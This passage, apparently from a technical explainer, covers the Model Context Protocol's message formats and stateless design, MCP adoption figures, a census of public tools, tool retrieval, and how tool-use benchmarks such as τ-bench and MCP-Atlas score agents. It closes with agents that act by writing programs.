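The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). It describes three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, such as ChatGPT or the travel assistant from earlier examples. The client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with a server. The server is a program that offers tools, and it can be a small program on the user's own computer, as Clubic's *Le MCP, c'est quoi ?* notes. Many servers pass requests to an existing API, so MCP adds a layer on top of APIs rather than replacing them.

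Suppose that an airline runs an MCP server. The client first asks which tools it offers, with a request whose method is `tools/list`. The reply below follows the format in the specification itself, Model Context Protocol (2026), with some metadata left out:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "book_flight",
        "description": "Books a seat at a quoted fare.",
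        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"fare_id": {"type": "string"}},
          "required": ["fare_id"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 3600000
  }
}
```

Without the protocol, a developer would write the same name, description and schema by hand for a particular model. The host converts them into its model provider's format and adds them to the model's input. The last field gives how long the client may reuse the list, in milliseconds, which here is an hour.

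When the model writes a call to `book_flight`, the host's client sends it to the server:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.airline.example
Mcp-Name: book_flight
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_flight",
            "arguments": {"fare_id": "F-2093"},
            "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
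                      {"name": "travel-assistant", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The lines at the top are headers, and they repeat the method and the name of the tool. A gateway in front of a company's servers can therefore block `book_flight`, or limit how often anyone calls it, without reading the rest of the message. The server must reject a request if its headers and body disagree. Otherwise a caller could name a harmless tool in the header to get past the gateway and call a different one in the body.

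The server may need something from the user before it can finish, such as approval of the price. In that case it returns a question in place of a result. This one is modelled on an example in the May 2026 preview of the release, Model Context Protocol (2026):

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "type": "elicitation",
      "message": "Pay 1,387.40 US dollars for this flight?",
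      "schema": {"type": "boolean"}
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJmYXJlIjoiRi0yMDkzIn0="
}
```

The client gets the answer and resends the original call with the answer and the unchanged `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to resume. The server can send such a question only while processing a client request, so a user shouldn't get a question about something that neither they nor their agent started.

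Supabase, a database company, plans to use these questions to confirm the cost of a new project or to confirm a query that would delete data. How well they work as a safeguard depends on the host, because the reply doesn't show whether a person read the question or the host's software approved it automatically.

### Why the protocol dropped sessions

Under the previous specification, the client and server had to open a session before the first call. The client sent an `initialize` message, the server issued a session number, and every later request carried that number. This was simple with one copy of the server, but a busy service runs many copies behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them.

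Suppose the airline ran three copies of its server, A, B and C, and the travel assistant opened its session with A. If the load balancer sent the next request to B, B had no record of the session. The airline had to either make the load balancer send all of that client's requests to A or keep the session data in a store that all three copies could read. Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* listed this conflict with load balancers among the gaps that large deployments had exposed.

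The July specification removed the opening exchange and the session number. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can handle it. Earlier versions also needed an open connection while the user considered the question about the fare. Now copy A can send the question and copy C can process the answer.

Some tasks still need the server to keep information between calls. If the airline lets a customer hold a fare, a `hold_fare` tool can return an identifier such as `hold_71`, which the model passes to `book_flight` as an ordinary argument. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and use it with several tools.

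One drawback is that application developers now have to manage the state themselves, as ITmedia's article on the revision notes. An identifier takes up few tokens, but a design that carries intermediate results through the conversation uses more context as the conversation grows. The identifier is also one more argument that the model can get wrong.

No newer specification had appeared by mid-November 2026. The project had aimed for December, but the Model Context Protocol's roadmap now gives 30 March 2027. New features can arrive between releases as extensions, which applications don't have to support. One of them, Tasks, lets a server answer a call with a reference to a long-running job, so the client can check on the job later. Another, still a draft in November, lets the client send a file straight to its destination. The model handles only details such as the file's name and size, so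 a 150-megabyte PDF doesn't have to pass through the context window.

### What the adoption figures count

The published figures measure several different things:

| Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 97 million SDK downloads a month | December 2025 | API Evangelist |
| Over 400 million SDK downloads a month | July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Close to 500 million SDK downloads a month | July 2026 | Model Context Protocol |
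| 10,000 active servers | December 2025 | API Evangelist |
| Over 950 servers in Claude's directory | July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Over 1.2 billion tool calls a month through Claude | Early 2026 | ITmedia |
| Tool calls by ChatGPT users at 98 times the January level | August 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |

The two download figures for July came out on the same day and are compatible, since Anthropic wrote only that the total had recently passed 400 million. Together with the December figure, they suggest that monthly downloads grew four- or fivefold in about eight months.

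The growth in SDK downloads is good evidence that developers are building with MCP, but poor evidence of how many people use the results. A package registry, the site from which developers get such libraries, counts a download whenever a machine fetches the SDK. If a company's automated tests start on a clean machine 100 times a day, they can add about 3,000 downloads a month without serving any users. Another company might download the SDK once, put a server online and answer millions of calls.

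The two figures for tool calls come closer to measuring use. But the foundation's figure for ChatGPT is a multiple of an unstated number, so it could describe a large service or one that had barely started in January. The Claude figure of 1.2 billion calls is more informative, but a single request may involve dozens of calls, so the number of tasks could be far smaller.

Figures from individual companies are rarer. According to ITmedia, Pinterest counted about 66,000 uses of MCP tools a month and estimated that they saved its staff 7,000 hours. That is more than six minutes per use, which is plausible for looking something up in an unfamiliar system, but it is the company's own estimate.

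### Stein's census of public tools

Stein's census sorted the tools on public MCP servers to find out what they do, which totals like these don't show. Its data run to February 2026. Stein searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), and added servers from Smithery, a public registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then used a language model to keep only real servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers and 177,436 tools. The same method gives about 4,900 tools for January 2025.

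Stein measured use by downloads from the two registries that supply most JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers, about one in five, had download data. Monthly downloads of these servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The download figure probably overstates software's share, because developers tend to download servers, while other people may add a ready-made connector to Claude, which the registries don't record. Stein checked this against Smithery's own count of uses, which included servers that run online, and found a share of 80%.

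Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the increase. Action tools still made up only 36% of published tools, while half of all published tools only read data.

The registries count downloads of servers, not of tools, however, so Stein's 65% figure assumes that each download represents one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 5 tools that read pages and 15 that click, type or submit forms. Each download then adds 15 uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads pages. The trend is solid evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but it doesn't show that 65% of what agents do is action.

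Most action tools related to occupations with medium stakes, such as running computer systems. Finance was the main exception, with more tools than expected for a high-stakes field. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein took the stakes from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect others, so they describe occupations rather than individual tools. A tool for a high-stakes occupation may do something minor, as with the medical tools, which could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

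AI agents also helped to write many of the servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for signs such as an AI agent listed as co-author of a change, or a settings file for a coding agent. One sign was enough, so a server where an agent fixed a single line counts the same as one that an agent wrote entirely. But many developers leave no such signs, and Stein considers the figures an underestimate.

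The census leaves out private tools, which may include most of what large companies use. Stein also expects the method to become less informative as agents rely more on general-purpose tools, and to stop being useful if they write their own tools on the spot.

### Finding one tool among thousands

A host can't give its model the whole public stock of tools. If each tool description took 200 tokens, somewhat more than the one for `get_exchange_rate` in the first example, all 177,436 descriptions would take about 35 million tokens, far more than a context window holds.

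Much smaller collections also use many tokens. The servers in Stein's census have about nine tools each, so a user who connects ten of them adds 90 descriptions, or 18,000 tokens, before asking anything. The harness resends them each time the model runs, so a task that takes 20 runs processes 360,000 tokens of tool descriptions, most of them for tools the agent never calls. Real descriptions can be much longer. Anthropic gave an example in November 2025 in which 58 tools from five servers took up about 55,000 tokens.

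Model providers can reduce the price by caching, which means storing their work on the start of an input and reusing it when the next input starts the same way. This works only if the descriptions stay in the same order, so under the July specification servers should list their tools in a consistent order. But cached descriptions still occupy the context window and give the model more options to confuse. According to the project's August 2026 roadmap, models tend to choose worse as the list of tools grows.

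One remedy is to retrieve a few relevant tools before the model runs. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The host computes a vector *t* for each tool description in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's vector *q* and ranks the tools by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *t*) = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| |*t*|)

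The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the question about the price of a flight in euros has the vector (0.8, 0.6):

| Tool | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| `get_exchange_rate` | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| `book_flight` | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
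| `calculate` | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| `resize_image` | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

If the host loads the top two tools, the model can look up the rate but has no calculator. The calculator ranks lower because its description mentions only arithmetic, while the question mentions flights and money. Loading three tools would solve the problem here, but in a collection of thousands, dozens of tools for travel and currency might rank above the calculator.

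The quality of the embedding model matters a great deal. Qin and colleagues trained one for ToolLLM on pairs of requests and suitable APIs. It scored about 85 out of 100 on a ranking measure, compared with about 45 for a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI and 17 for keyword matching, but it had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of request as the test. Poor retrieval can also be worse than none, as in the Gorilla experiments, where an ordinary search program often supplied the wrong documentation.

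The other remedy is to let the model search for the tools it needs. The host loads one tool, which searches the descriptions of all the others, and the harness adds a full description to the context only when a search finds it. In the currency example, the model might first search for "convert currency" and find `get_exchange_rate`. Once it has the rate, it can search for "arithmetic" and find `calculate`. If each search returns three tools, the descriptions take 1,400 tokens (200 for the search tool and 1,200 for the six results) instead of 18,000. Each search requires an extra run of the model, so this isn't worthwhile for an agent with only five tools.

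When Anthropic introduced such a tool in November 2025, it reported that tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the newer Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%, in internal tests with large collections of MCP tools. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has since replaced both models. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 may mean that better models handle long lists of tools better, though Opus 4.5 also had less room to improve.

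Unlike a full list, a tool search can miss the right tool. The model may then conclude that no such tool exists and give up, or it may attempt the task with a worse one. The wording of descriptions therefore matters even more, and a dishonest server operator can exploit this by writing descriptions that match many searches. Some harnesses instead save context by having the model write code that calls MCP tools.

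The MCP project is working on a version of the same idea within the protocol, where a server first offers a few tools and reveals more as the conversation narrows. This would help with a server that has a hundred tools, but the host must already be connected to it. For servers that nobody has connected to yet, another working group is drafting a standard public description of what a server offers, which a registry could read without connecting to the server.

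## What tool-use benchmarks measure

Anthropic measured the benefit of its tool search with internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. Public benchmarks let people compare models on the same tasks, but they count different things as success. Suppose a user asks the travel assistant to book the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon and give the price in euros. A benchmark could compare the model's call to `book_flight` with a correct one, look for the reservation in the airline's database, or check the price in the final reply. An assistant that books the right seat but misquotes the price would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

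### Checking the call

API-Bank and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mainly test whether a model writes the right call. According to *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), API-Bank runs the model's call and compares the result with the expected one, while BFCL compares syntax trees, the method used to score Gorilla, and also checks calls by running them.

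These checks catch an invented tool, a missing argument or a wrong value, including the swapped currencies that passed the schema check in the flight example. But a strict comparison can reject a correct call, because `0.8613 * 1387.40` and `1387.40 * 0.8613` are different arguments with the same product. Running both calls and comparing the results avoids this problem, although a wrong call will occasionally return the right result by chance.

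Checking single calls doesn't test whether the model would ask for a missing order number, follow the company's rules or make sensible use of the result. Some of BFCL's questions are also very easy. *ParaTool*, a 2026 paper on training models to use tools, leaves out the benchmark's two simplest categories because their questions state which tool to use. BFCL has added tasks that run over several turns of conversation.

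### Checking the state left behind

Other benchmarks check what the agent has changed by the end of a run. In AppWorld, released in 2024, agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as those for shopping, email and payments. The tests check for both the changes the user wanted and any that nobody requested, so an agent fails if it pays the right friend but also deletes an old message.

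*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent in conversation with a simulated customer. The agent has to get the details it needs by talking to the customer, whereas earlier tests such as BFCL gave it everything in one message. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. The agent has tools for using the database of a shop or an airline, and a document of company rules. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

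In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. As with SENTINEL's main reward, a run scores 1 only if the database and the reply are both right. Here the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up any information it has access to.

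Checking the final database and the reply catches wrong items, false claims of success and many broken rules. For example, the shop allows only one exchange per order, and in one run GPT-4o exchanged a single item and then could not exchange the other. But an agent that returns the right item without asking for confirmation still passes, even though it has broken the rules. An agent that does nothing would also pass any task where the rules require a refusal and the reply needs no particular figure, because the correct final database is the same as the starting one.

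GPT-4o was the best model tested in 2024, completing 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the rule document, its retail score fell only to 56.8%, so most of its retail successes probably required little more than common sense. On airline tasks, which have more elaborate rules on baggage and cancellation, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

They also read 40 failed retail runs. Four failed because of mistakes in the tasks. Of the other 36, 55% involved wrong tool-call arguments or wrong information given to the customer, 25% involved a wrong decision, and 19% involved a request the agent only partly completed.

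The successor, τ²-bench, supplied the retail test for SENTINEL. It also has 114 telecom tasks in which both the agent and the customer can use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). This resembles technical support, where the agent can't do everything itself and has to tell the customer what to try.

### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that gets the same request right each time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. To estimate it, they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and average this quantity over all tasks:

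pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The more familiar measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and its estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). For a task with 6 successes in 8 runs, the two measures differ widely:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 6 / 8 | 75% |
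| All four attempts succeed (pass^4) | C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15 / 70 | 21% |
| At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | 1 − C(2, 4) / C(8, 4) = 1 − 0 / 70 | 100% |

Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%. This method gives too high a result on average, because 75% is an estimate from eight runs and taking a power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

Pass@k is often reasonable for programming problems, since automated tests can pick out the attempt that works. It is less suitable for customer service, because a customer whose order the agent has wrongly cancelled doesn't benefit if three other attempts go better.

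GPT-4o's retail score fell from over 60% when it had to solve a task once to under 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have solved some tasks almost always and others rarely. This is better for a company than uniform unreliability, because the company can give the agent only the kinds of request it handles well.

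### Errors over many steps

τ-bench also suits the study of how errors build up over a conversation, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. The usual model of this is simple. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, an agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance over ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and over twenty steps it is about 36%.

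Agents can recover from errors, though. If the travel assistant omits the `to` argument, the harness returns an error and the model can rewrite the call. If an agent fixes four out of five mistakes, its effective failure rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, and its chance of completing ten steps rises to about 90%. Swapped currencies cause no error message, so the model is less likely to notice them.

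The steps also depend on each other. If the model has the wrong exchange rate, it can multiply correctly and still get the wrong price. Noorain and colleagues measured this effect with artificial functions, where each result determined the next tool and its argument. In six-step chains, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the right call 57% of the time when the researchers supplied a correct history, but only 18% when it had to continue from its own history.

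Most of that gap comes from the scoring. Noorain and colleagues compared each call with a fixed correct sequence, and a model that had gone wrong once couldn't return to that sequence because it had never seen the values it needed. None of 580 wrong steps led back to it. When they instead checked whether each call correctly continued from the value the model actually held, earlier mistakes reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for the other model with enough data. This is a small preprint on artificial tasks, and both estimates are uncertain, but the problem with the scoring doesn't depend on them.

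A test that checks only the final state can pass an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Some mistakes can't be corrected, such as using up the only exchange that the shop permits.

### Why scores on live services drift

ToolBench, the collection of RapidAPI tasks built for ToolLLM, used real services. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested its APIs for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of calls still worked. They also reran four of the original methods, and all four scored lower than first reported. A model could therefore appear worse than an older one just because it was tested later.

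The scoring was unstable too. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each task was solvable, and a task that it judged unsolvable counted as a pass. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same 200 tasks with step-by-step reasoning and with the depth-first search from ToolLLM. These are the first runs of each:

| Method | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged correct | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
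| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 19 | 33.0 |
| Depth-first search | 68 | 17 | 50.5 |

Depth-first search produced two fewer correct answers but scored 17.5 points higher, mostly because the judge changed its mind about which tasks were possible.

StableToolBench replaces the live services with a virtual server. When an agent makes a call, the server first looks for the same call in a cache of about 165,000 stored responses. If the call isn't there, the server tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The server caches each new response. Guo and colleagues also had three models select the solvable tasks in advance, which left 765 of 1,100. They also replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge.

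Scores now stayed within their normal variation when half of the working APIs were switched off. The better test also supported ToolLLM's conclusion about search, as depth-first search still beat step-by-step reasoning, by 63.0% to 46.6% for one version of GPT-3.5.

A simulated API returns answers that are plausible but not necessarily true. A made-up temperature is enough to test whether an agent can request the weather, but not whether it would give the user the right temperature. The new judge also agreed with people on only 74% of the answers in a small sample. The simulator's behavior could change too, because it relied on GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model that its owner could change. A follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), trained its own models to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs.

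*LiveMCPBench* (2025) presents MCP as another way around unstable APIs, because it gives benchmarks a uniform interface. But MCP only standardises the messages, so the service behind an MCP server can still change its data, limits or login rules.

### Checking finished work and final answers

Toolathlon and MCPMark test agents on live software through MCP and verify the result of each task with its own script. The script can check a whole piece of work, such as whether a spreadsheet has the right rows and total. It can miss errors its author didn't think to test for, such as sending a copy of the spreadsheet to the wrong person, and it may reject a valid solution the author didn't expect.

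The scripts take a lot of work, which keeps these benchmarks small. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) lists Toolathlon as having 108 tasks with 604 tools from 32 servers, and MCPMark as having 127 tasks with about 50 tools from five servers. A score of 50% on 108 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with about three points on 1,000 tasks.

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks, which draw on 220 tools from 36 real servers. It can be this large because it checks only the agent's written answer. People wrote the tasks, spending an average of 4.6 hours on each, and most tasks need three to six tool calls. The user's message doesn't name which tools to use, so the agent has to choose from 10 to 25, including 5 to 10 that are plausible but not needed.

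In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, and the date and locality of the company's own campaign with the highest engagement. The agent has three useful tools, for searching papers and the note-taking service Notion, and nine distractors. The reference answer consists of five claims:

1. the title of the paper
2. its abstract
3. that three campaigns tie for the highest engagement
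4. their starting dates
5. their localities

A language model scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The average is the task's coverage, and the agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75. GLM-4.5 found the paper, then searched a memory server for the campaigns but never looked in Notion. The memory server returned only records about a construction company, and GLM-4.5 told the user that the data was unavailable. Its coverage was (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4, so it failed.

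This method catches incomplete research, invented facts and misread results. It can't distinguish a fact the agent looked up from one it remembered or guessed, and it doesn't penalise wasteful calls. The judge's instructions also generally allow numbers within 5% of the right one, so a reply of €1,140 could pass for the flight that cost €1,194.97.

In the May 2026 revision, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest pass rate of the 20 models, at 82.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 78.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest pass rate, at 40.2%.

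A judge model also classified the failed runs, using 11 types of failure. Four concern the tool calls, such as wrong parameters or no call at all, and seven are "cognitive", such as stopping early or misreading a result. Cognitive failures made up 63.3% of the total, but the proportions varied a lot between models. For example, o3 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, made no tool call in 40.1% of its failures.

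The boundary between the two groups is not very firm. Bandi and colleagues classify GLM-4.5's failure on the advertising task as a wrong choice of tool, but one could equally say that it gave up too early. The 63.3% figure is good evidence that forming calls correctly is no longer the main obstacle for these models, but weaker evidence about what the main obstacle is.

### Two versions of MCP-Atlas

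In the first version of the paper, the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, with 62.3%. It would be a mistake to read the rise to 82.2% as 20 points of progress, because the test changed. In April 2026 Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, upgraded the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. Four models appear in both versions:

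| Model | First version (%) | May 2026 revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8 | 59.5 |
| o3 Pro | 43.6 | 44.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.5 points without any new training, so under the same rules it trails Muse Spark by about 12 points rather than 20. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules, since some models may also have run with different reasoning settings. The larger gains of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the old rules lowered some models' scores more than others.

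The two versions also differ on why models fail. In the first, 56.7% of failures were tool-use errors, and the most common type was "no tools called". That version used different failure categories and included much weaker models, such as GPT-4o, which passed only 7.2% of tasks. Stronger models in that version had a smaller share of tool-use errors, which fits the later finding that most failures are cognitive.

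In late October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's leaderboard with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about ±2 points, and the leader's range overlaps with those of the next four models. Scale AI runs the models in its own harness, which gives them the user's request and the tools but no system prompt to guide their behaviour. The harness varies slightly between models because it uses each provider's recommended format for tool calls, where there is one.

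### Is tool use solved?

A score of 88% shows that a leading model can usually find and combine information when it has a short list of tools that includes the right ones. It does not show that tool use in general is solved, though some doubts about these scores are more serious than others.

One possible doubt is that models have trained on the answers. Half of the tasks are public, and Scale AI keeps the other half private to detect this. It publishes scores for the public half and for the full set, from which one can calculate the private half:

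| Model | Public tasks (%) | Private tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| o3 Pro | 48.8 | 40.2 |

Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public half, and the average gap across all 20 was nearly six points. The private tasks are probably harder for many models. Memorisation could also produce such a gap, but it doesn't explain o3 Pro's gap of 8.6 points, because the paper that introduced the public tasks had already tested o3 Pro, so the model existed before their release. Scale AI doesn't publish the split for the newer leaders, and outsiders can't rerun the private half. Independent reruns would be useful because Meta, whose model leads the table, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025.

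The choice of judge matters less. Bandi and colleagues had three models score every answer, and each tested model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points across the judges. Muse Spark came first with all three. There was no obvious favouritism, as Claude Opus 4.6 ranked Claude Opus 4.7 fifth, while the judges from Google and OpenAI ranked it second and third. All three judges could still make the same mistakes. In the first version, the judge agreed with the majority of three people on 78 of 100 sampled tasks.

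The pass mark has a larger effect. It requires coverage of 0.75, so an answer with four claims can omit one and still pass. Raising it to 0.90 lowers Muse Spark's May score from 82.2% to 71.2% and GPT-5.5's from 75.3% to 56.4%. The stricter mark is more relevant for a user who needs every figure in a report to be right. The published results come from one run per task, so there is no pass^k for MCP-Atlas, and an 88% average doesn't show how often a model would succeed eight times in a row on the same task.

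The most serious limitation of MCP-Atlas is that its tasks only involve reading data. Bandi and colleagues excluded actions such as sending messages and changing records because they would alter the live services. The agent also gets only one message from the user and can't ask questions. MCP-Atlas could therefore test whether the travel assistant finds the cheapest fare, but not whether it books that fare, waits for approval or avoids booking twice after a timeout. Stein found that action tools, which MCP-Atlas leaves out, are growing fastest in use.

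Performance also falls sharply when tools stop working properly. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, took existing benchmarks and made some of the tools fail. Six kinds of failure produced an explicit problem, such as a timeout or a rejected login, and three silently returned incomplete, outdated or false data. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, scores fell in 69 of 70 cases, by up to 46.7 points. Three of the larger models scored as follows:

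| Model | τ²-bench telecom, normal (%) | With failures (%) | BFCL multi-turn, normal (%) | With failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 71.1 | 81.5 | 54.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.5 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.8 | 25.4 | 59.5 | 26.0 |

Chen and colleagues chose deliberately harsh conditions, giving each call a 40% chance of going wrong until the task reached five random failures. Even a perfect agent would lose some points to false data it could not check. The seven models did not include leading closed models such as Muse Spark or Claude, whose scores could drop less. But GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 each solved about nine in ten telecom tasks under normal conditions and lost more than 20 points under the harsh ones, so a high score with reliable tools does not guarantee one with unreliable tools.

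## Acting by writing programs or operating a screen

Most of the agents described so far write one structured call, read the result and then write the next. An agent can also write a program that makes many calls and returns only the outcome, or it can operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Writing programs reduces how much text the model has to read, and operating a screen gives it access to software that has no API. Both make it harder for a person to see and approve what the agent is about to do.

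### The invoice task

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find the three largest of 200 invoices and email their total to the finance department. The agent has three tools: `list_invoices` returns the 200 invoice numbers, `get_invoice` returns one invoice, and `send_email` sends a message. Assume the request and tool descriptions take 1,000 tokens, the list of numbers takes another 1,000, and each invoice takes 200, including the call that fetches it.

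If the model makes one call at a time, it runs 203 times: once to request the list, 200 times to request invoices, once to send the email and once to report back. The context grows to about 42,000 tokens, and because the harness resends the history for every run, the model reads about 4.5 million tokens in total. It also has to find the three largest amounts by reading all 200.

Many current models can write several calls before they stop, and the harness then runs them together. This reduces the task to four runs, but all 200 invoices still enter the context.

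Alternatively, the model can write this program, which the harness runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code):

```python
invoices, unread = [], []
for number in list_invoices():
    try:
        invoices.append(get_invoice(number))
    except TimeoutError:
        unread.append(number)

if unread:
    print("Could not read:", unread)
else:
    invoices.sort(key=lambda inv: inv["amount"], reverse=True)
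    total = sum(inv["amount"] for inv in invoices[:3])
    send_email(to="finance@company.example",
               body=f"The three largest invoices total {total}.")
    print("Sent. Total:", total)
```

Only the printed line returns to the model, which then writes its reply.

| Method | Model runs | Largest context (tokens) | Tokens read over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 203 | 42,000 | 4.5 million |
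| All invoices requested together | 4 | 42,000 | 87,000 |
| Program | 2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

The loop replaces 200 runs of the model, and the variable `invoices` keeps the records in the sandbox, outside the context window. The error handling lets the program continue after a timeout but keeps it from sending the email with a total that might omit the largest invoice. If the program crashes, the model gets Python's error message and can correct the code.

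The saving depends on the tools. If `list_invoices` could sort by amount and return the top three, a single call would replace the loop. The program also relies on assumptions the model made before it saw any invoices. If some invoices are in euros and others in dollars, the program adds the amounts as if they were in the same currency, whereas a model that reads each invoice might notice the difference.

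### From Code as Policies to CodeAct

The idea of acting through programs became prominent in robotics. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a code-writing model from OpenAI turn spoken-style commands into Python for Google's robots. The Python called functions for perception, such as finding an object's position, and functions for movement. Here is an example in the same style, for the command "move the cup right, 5 cm at a time, until it is past the plate":

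```python
while get_pos("cup")[0] <= get_pos("plate")[0]:
    put_first_on_second("cup", get_pos("cup") + [0.05, 0])
```

A loop in the program checks a cup's position after every movement without running the model again. Earlier systems had the model choose from a fixed set of trained skills, so a command to move something "a bit" to the right required a skill for exactly that. When a program called a function that didn't exist, the system prompted the model to write it, and later programs could reuse that function.

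Before running any code, the system rejected import statements, names starting with two underscores, and the Python commands `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code. These checks limited what software the program could access, but they could not detect whether a permitted movement would knock over a glass. *Code as Agent Harness (2026)*, a later review, credits Code as Policies with giving clear form to the use of programs as the control interface.

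Other projects applied the idea outside robotics. Hu and colleagues describe program-aided language models, which use code for exact arithmetic, and ViperGPT, which uses it to coordinate tools for understanding images. The Minecraft agent Voyager acts by writing JavaScript.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, compared code directly with structured calls. Their method, CodeAct, uses Python for every action. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with the actions written as Python, as JSON or as text in a fixed format. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, did as follows:

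| Action format | Tasks solved (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.4 | 5.5 |
| JSON | 52.4 | 7.6 |
| Text | 53.7 | 7.7 |

The test stopped each run after ten turns, so some of the gap may come from JSON runs that hit this limit. Code also didn't help every model. Claude Instant solved 20.7% of tasks with Python and 31.7% with JSON, and no open model solved more than 16% in any format. These are old models, but the comparison shows the benefit depended on the model's ability to write working code.

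### Calling tools from a sandbox

Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare have since applied this approach to MCP, and Cloudflare calls it "code mode". The harness presents each MCP tool as a function, with a stub that gives the function's name and arguments but not its code. The harness typically gives the model only two tools, one to search for stubs and one to run a program. When the program calls a function, the sandbox passes the call to the MCP server and keeps the result.

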